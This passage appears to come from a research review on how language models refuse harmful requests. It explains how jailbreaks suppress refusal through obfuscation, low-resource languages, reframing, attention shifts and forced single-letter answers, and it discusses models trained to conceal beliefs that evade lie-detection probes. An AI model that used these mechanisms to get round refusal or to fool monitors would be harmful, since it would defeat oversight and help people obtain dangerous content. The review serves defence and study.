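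For harmful requests, there is stronger evidence that models keep the ability to answer than that they hold an answer. Orgad and colleagues found that a model could still refuse after they removed the weights most important for harmful answers, and could still produce harmful answers after they removed those most important for refusal. When they removed the weights for harmful answers and also prevented refusal, the model often wrote incoherent text. Writing a harmful answer therefore depends on its own set of weights, and disabling refusal doesn't simply reveal a finished answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability, so much of the knowledge had remained, though some of the restored answers imitated the form of harmful content without its substance.

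Political censorship is a case of withholding that no experimenter designed. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refused or made false claims but occasionally answered correctly, so they had at least some of the facts. As with the secret-keeping models, a correct answer on one attempt doesn't show that the facts were active during a refusal on another.

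In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models that reason before responding, and found that the written reasoning affects whether the model refuses. In some of these models, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. Liu and colleagues found the withheld letter at the position just before the first word, but in reasoning models that position may come too early to show what the final response will withhold.

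### What a probe can tell an auditor

An auditor might use a probe to check whether a model holds dangerous information or is concealing a belief. The probe built by Liu and colleagues would be a poor measure of how secure a refusal is, because it reads the answer perfectly from a model that refuses every time. Liu and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a small change releases the answer, whether the reverse change stops it, and whether the model then writes a full refusal.

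Failing to find an answer is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. When asked direct questions, Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models often left no trace of the secret for internal readouts to detect, yet methods that used only text uncovered it more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model. The way researchers build a test model can also make probing look too easy. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers trained some models without unrelated conversations. This left unusually strong traces of the secret in the activations, making internal readouts of the Taboo model unrealistically effective.

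Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. On the trained models, the median was only 0.50 to 0.65, and chance is 0.50. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

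Probes did better on the censored Qwen3 models. Casademunt and colleagues found that linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected false responses about as well as the same model did when asked to judge them. The two results don't directly conflict, because censoring a subject may leave different traces than training a model to deny a specific belief. An auditor would need to know which kind of concealment a probe had been tested on before trusting it on another.

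## How jailbreaks keep refusal from taking effect

A jailbreak makes a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Refusal depends on a series of steps, from detecting harm to promoting the words of a refusal, and a jailbreak can succeed by disrupting any of them. The model may not recognise the harm before it starts to answer. Other features may suppress the features that would produce a refusal. Or the model may detect the harm, but too little of that signal may reach the position where the response begins.

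*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) divides jailbreaks into those that wrap the original request in other text and those that rewrite it. A wrapped request still contains the words that would normally trigger detection, so the absence of those words can't explain why the model doesn't refuse.

### Recognising the request too late

Lindsey and colleagues traced a partly successful jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a simple word puzzle hid the dangerous subject of the request. Claude wrote the hidden word and began giving harmful information, but after one sentence it refused to continue.

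The attribution graph suggests that Claude had not identified the subject before writing the word for it. Separate groups of features each promoted one part of the word in the output, and no feature represented the whole word. Claude also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which is consistent with assembling it piece by piece. At that point, the refusal features had no signal of harm to respond to.

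Writing the word didn't cause a refusal either. Features for the subject and for a "how to" request were both active, but Claude hadn't yet combined them into a request for instructions on that subject. The two most relevant harm or refusal features reached only about 30% and 10% of the activation they had on the direct request. To test this explanation, the researchers activated a feature for the combined request at the hidden word. Doing so activated the general harmful-request features and could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating features for the subject alone raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most.

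Claude made the connection only after restating the request at the start of its answer. The features for the combined request then reached about 80% of their usual activation, but the probability of refusing was still only about 5%. Claude was partway through a sentence, and the most likely next words continued it. Lindsey and colleagues examined the plausible alternatives at each later word and found that Claude would very probably carry on to the end of the clause or sentence. The harmful-request features, together with features for the start of a new sentence, promoted "However" and a refusal only after Claude reached that point.

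The graph explains why Claude's refusal was delayed better than it explains why Claude eventually refused. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features but held attention fixed, Claude still refused, usually without saying "However". When they let attention change as well, Claude kept complying. The new-sentence features must therefore enable refusal largely by changing what some attention heads attend to, an effect the graph can't show. The evidence also comes from a single prompt, which the researchers chose because their method gave a clear result on it.

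### Harm signals that are too weak

The language of a request can also keep a model from recognising harm. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on harmful requests in 18 languages. They sorted the languages into four groups by the amount of training data available. When they translated the requests directly, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% in the group with the most data and over 70% in the two groups with the least.

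They found that in the third group, linear probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even where the models often complied. But in parts of the fourth group, the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance in late layers, so the models may barely have represented the harm.

Ifebi and colleagues attribute the first failure to a mismatch of directions. If later components respond to harm along one direction, a harm signal of strength h at an angle θ to it supplies only

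h · cos θ.

If the harm direction in another language is 60° from the English one, half of its signal lies along the English direction, and at 85° only 9% does. The measured angles were 40° to 65° in the best-resourced group of languages and close to 90° in the worst-resourced group. The larger angles are hard to interpret because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. An angle near 90° may only mean that the probe found no reliable harm direction in that language.

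Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which a model had an adequate harm signal and something then suppressed its refusal. This counts against treating every jailbreak as suppression. But their classification covers only directly translated requests, and jailbreaks that reframe a request could work differently. They also based the classification on activations without intervening on them.

### Safety features held down by other features

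Swain and Dutta looked for inhibition in reframed requests. Their score for silenced features multiplies three terms:

score = z(drive) · z(suppression) · importance.

A feature's drive is its alignment with the residual stream, and its suppression is the negative input it receives. For each, z is how many standard deviations its average over refused requests is above or below the mean for the model's safety features. A feature's importance is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers set the feature to zero.

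The score is also positive when drive and suppression are both below average, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. One Gemma 3 feature has values of −0.72 and −0.68 and an importance of 0.72, which gives a score of 0.35. It ranks among the suppressed safety features even though it receives less negative input than most of the others.

For each of five models, Swain and Dutta chose 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. They then set each feature to zero on up to 100 refused requests. For between 78% and 100% of the features, this turned at least one refusal into compliance, and for the most important one it did so 82.5% of the time. The method finds only features that are normally active during a refusal, which a jailbreak might turn off.

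An automated attacker then reframed refused requests, without changing their substance, until the model complied. The table shows the highest-scoring of the features that Swain and Dutta compared in each of three chat models.

| Model | Negative input, relative to the refused version | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.0 times | −80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 times | −60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.3 times | −33% |

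Of the 30 features compared in these models, 20 became less active, and negative input rose for 19 of those. Inhibition would produce this pattern, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Swain and Dutta started from the requests on which each feature was most active, so its activation would probably have fallen after almost any rewording. Rewordings that failed to jailbreak the model would have shown how large a fall to expect from rewording alone. The comparison also leaves out four higher-scoring features in Gemma 3, and the three highest-scoring features it includes all have below-average drive and suppression. In the base model Gemma 2 2B, negative input at least tripled for all ten features tested, yet only three became less active.

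Swain and Dutta provide better evidence by leaving the request unchanged and amplifying the features that suppress a given safety feature. At the strongest setting, the safety feature's activation fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals became compliance. Amplifying random active features from the same layers by the same amount lowered the activation by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into compliance. At weaker settings, closer to the rise in suppressor activation during real jailbreaks, amplifying the suppressors turned 9% to 18% of refusals into compliance.

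The control makes it unlikely that general damage explains most of the effect. But the suppressors also influence other parts of the model, so they may have caused some of the compliance without acting through the safety feature. A stricter test would amplify the suppressors while holding that feature at its original activation.

How important a feature is for refusal doesn't predict whether a jailbreak will suppress it. The Gemma 3 feature whose removal changed 82.5% of refusals became 16% more active in the jailbreaks. A model may need a feature to refuse, but a jailbreak can still succeed by weakening something else.

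### Why restoring one feature rarely helps

Swain and Dutta tried to restore refusal in Gemma 2 2B by reactivating individual features, and succeeded in only 27 of 182 cases. If the jailbreak had worked by silencing one essential feature, reactivating that feature should have brought the refusal back. The test was weaker than it looks, because seven of the ten features hadn't become less active on the reframed requests, so there was no lost activation to restore. But reactivating the three that had become much less active worked little better, and restored refusal in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases.

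Refusal here behaves like an AND gate, so restoring one input does nothing if the jailbreak has also weakened the others. On two-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B was told not to answer, refusal was also easier to remove than to restore.

Reducing suppressor activity on jailbroken requests made the safety features more active but didn't reliably restore refusal. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features. A defence based on this mechanism would probably have to restore a whole set of them.

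### Attention that moves away from the request

A model can also lose track of a harmful request that is still in front of it. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this in four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attention head, they computed

attention rate = attention to the request with the added text / attention to the request alone,

reading the attention just before the first word of the response.

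In one kind of attack, a program repeatedly changes the added text to make compliance more likely. During this attack, the median attention rate in Gemma 2 9B fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. A head's weights must add up to 1, so any added text takes some attention, which could explain the starting value of 0.8. It can't explain the later fall, because the text's length stayed the same. For two other kinds of attack, the researchers replaced random parts of the added text with filler. The more they replaced, the more attention the request received and the less often the attack worked.

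This might be attention inhibition, but we can't tell from the attention weights alone. As with logits, the request's share of attention falls whether its own score drops or the added text's score rises. Comparing the scores before the softmax would help separate the two cases.

The heads that matter most for detecting harm may also differ from the median head. Information about the harm may already have moved to later tokens, so the final position could receive it without attending to the request. Falling attention is a consistent sign of these jailbreaks, but Hu and colleagues haven't shown that it makes them work.

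### Refusal falls further than harm

Early research on jailbreaks suggested that they make a request look less harmful to the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak in four older chat models. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. But the size of the drop didn't correspond to how often a type of jailbreak worked. In Qwen1.5 14B, one type succeeded 97% of the time despite lowering the signal relatively little. Ball and colleagues noted that their evidence was correlational and that lower perceived harm might not be the only mechanism.

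Ball and colleagues' main measurement may also have mixed harm with refusal. They took it at the tag that closes the user's instruction, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues later found that positions after the instruction carry more information about refusal than about harm. When Ball and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens of the request, the drop was smaller in three of the four models, as one would expect if refusal had fallen more than harm.

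In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues tried to measure harm detection and refusal separately in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harm, then treated the features common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. This supports the idea that detecting harm activates refusal.

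They then took disguised harmful requests, had another model restate them plainly, and kept those whose plain version the original model refused. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised versions than on the plain ones.

| Model | Features | Successful jailbreaks | Failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
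| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

The failed jailbreaks are a useful control because disguising a request affects the refusal features much less when the model still refuses. In Llama, successful jailbreaks left the harm features almost as active as before, so they seem to block refusal mainly after the model detects harm. In Gemma, they made both the harm and refusal features much less active, so they may have weakened detection as well.

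These figures don't show what lowered the refusal features. The harm features could have supplied less input, other features could have inhibited the refusal features, or attention could have failed to carry the harm signal forward. The sample of harm features is also incomplete, because Yeo and colleagues searched only among features whose decoders pointed roughly along the refusal direction. They would have missed harm signals that point elsewhere.

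In one Gemma example, researchers added a short framing phrase to an unchanged harmful request and measured the refusal features after each word. A single word caused most of the drop in their activation. After that word, suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features little further, which could mean that the word had already cut the connection between them. But the refusal features were already nearly inactive and couldn't drop much further, so the example doesn't show how the word acted.

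### When the answer has to be one letter

An instruction about answer format can lower refusal without disguising the request. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the questions with and without the answer options.

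Llama refused about 10% of the open-ended versions and Qwen about 1%. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused in open-ended form. When Llama could answer one of these usually refused questions correctly, telling it to reply with a single letter lowered the probability of "I", its usual first word in a refusal, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling it that the question was multiple-choice, without asking for a single letter, left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52, so the single-letter instruction caused most of the drop.

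The refusal signal was also weaker for multiple-choice questions. In an early-to-middle layer of Llama, the cosine similarity between the model's state and the refusal direction was about 0.11 for the open questions it usually refused, 0.04 for their multiple-choice versions, and 0.03 for harmless requests. In Qwen, the difference was small and based on few refused questions.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the heads that select an answer letter suppress refusal. When they ablated the heads that most promoted the letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, ablating the letter-promoting heads didn't restore refusal.

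That result could occur without the heads suppressing anything. If the ablation lowered the letters' logits by about 2 and left the logit of "I" unchanged, the softmax could produce the same change in both probabilities. The heads also act much later than the layer where the refusal signal was already weak, so they can't have caused that weakness. The format instruction clearly lowers refusal in Llama, but the component responsible is still unknown.

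Whatever the mechanism, a WMDP score in safety testing measures a model's knowledge and reveals little about whether the model would provide that information in conversation. Llama answered the questions it usually refused in open form about as accurately as the others. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside the score. The score could also understate a model's knowledge if the prompt suggests a harmful purpose, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on two-choice questions fell close to guessing when users stated one.

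### Small models, automated judges and imperfect features

Apart from the single case in Claude, all this evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The mechanisms may change with scale or better safety training. Removing the single most important feature changed 81% of refusals in Gemma 2 2B and 54% in Qwen3-8B, which also refused more of the harmful requests. Swain and Dutta suggest that better-aligned models spread refusal over more features. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if they are right, suppressing one feature would matter less in a leading chat model than in the models they tested.

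Most of these studies used automated judges to label responses as compliance. Three judges agreed on 94% to 97% of Swain and Dutta's labels for successful jailbreaks, so one judge's quirks are unlikely to have produced the results, though language models can share the same errors. The multilingual results are more vulnerable to mislabeling, because Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent response that wasn't a refusal as compliance. A harmless response from a model that misunderstood the request would have counted too. Ball and colleagues found a similar problem when they read responses by hand. One type of jailbreak had a high measured success rate in Qwen1.5 14B, but the model often only repeated the question.

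The transcoders are a separate source of error, because their dictionary may lack an important safety feature or whatever suppresses it. Swain and Dutta also calculate negative input from fixed weights, which can't prove inhibition on their own. Their amplification experiment provides the missing evidence for the features they tested, but the other connections are still hypotheses.

### Defences and what they cost

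Several groups have turned these findings into defences. Ball and colleagues averaged the difference that a type of jailbreak makes to the model's state, then subtracted the resulting vector while the model processed other jailbreaks. They tested this on jailbreaks that had all worked before. The average success rate fell to 14% or less for every vector, and to under 5% for most. Subtracting a random vector left 57% to 71% successful. The side effect they noticed was occasional repetition in the answers. Vectors from one type of jailbreak worked against very different types, so the jailbreaks probably share some effect on the model, though it may not be suppression.

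Feature-based mitigation is meant to make a narrower change. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Swain and Dutta select features by comparing harmful requests with their jailbroken versions, then steer those features. Their results suggest such a defence should act on many features at once.

Hu and colleagues tried to counter the loss of attention by sharpening each head's attention, giving the highest-scoring positions a larger share. They compared this with two existing defences that alter the input. The table gives averages over four models. The win rate is how often, on ordinary requests, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

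| Defence | Jailbreaks that still worked | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Sharpening requires no extra computation, whereas SmoothLLM processes each request about 20 times. But sharpening doesn't always return attention to the harmful request. If the request has 30% of a head's attention and a single position in the added text has 70%, squaring the weights and rescaling them leaves the request with 16%. Hu and colleagues accept that sharpening may sometimes work by making the model miss the request. Sharpening also protected some models much better than others, with 28% of the jailbreaks still working on Gemma 2 9B and 75% on Mistral 7B.

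A monitor could instead read the harm signal directly and flag a request even when the model complies. Llama's harm features stayed active in successful jailbreaks, which favours this approach. Swain and Dutta trained a probe on the components of their score, and it separated harmless requests from refused ones with an AUROC of 0.79 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.72 in Qwen3-8B. A probe on ordinary feature activations scored 0.67 and 0.42. Because 0.42 is worse than chance, that baseline may have been badly fitted. The test also used requests that the models already refuse, whereas a monitor most needs to catch harmful requests that they answer.

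Yeo and colleagues trained classifiers on plainly worded requests and tested them on successful jailbreaks. They counted a jailbreak as correctly classified when the classifier labelled it harmless, in line with the model's failure to refuse. In Llama, a classifier that used only refusal features scored 0.66, and one that used the full activations scored 0.03. The second classifier was therefore better at detecting harm on this test, since it labelled about 97% of the jailbreaks harmful and the first labelled only about 34%. The refusal features are better at predicting that a jailbreak will work than at detecting harm. The classifier on full activations may not be a good monitor either, because the test contained only harmful requests and a classifier that flagged everything would have done just as well. False alarms on harmless requests with similar wording could make the full-activation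 classifier unusable.
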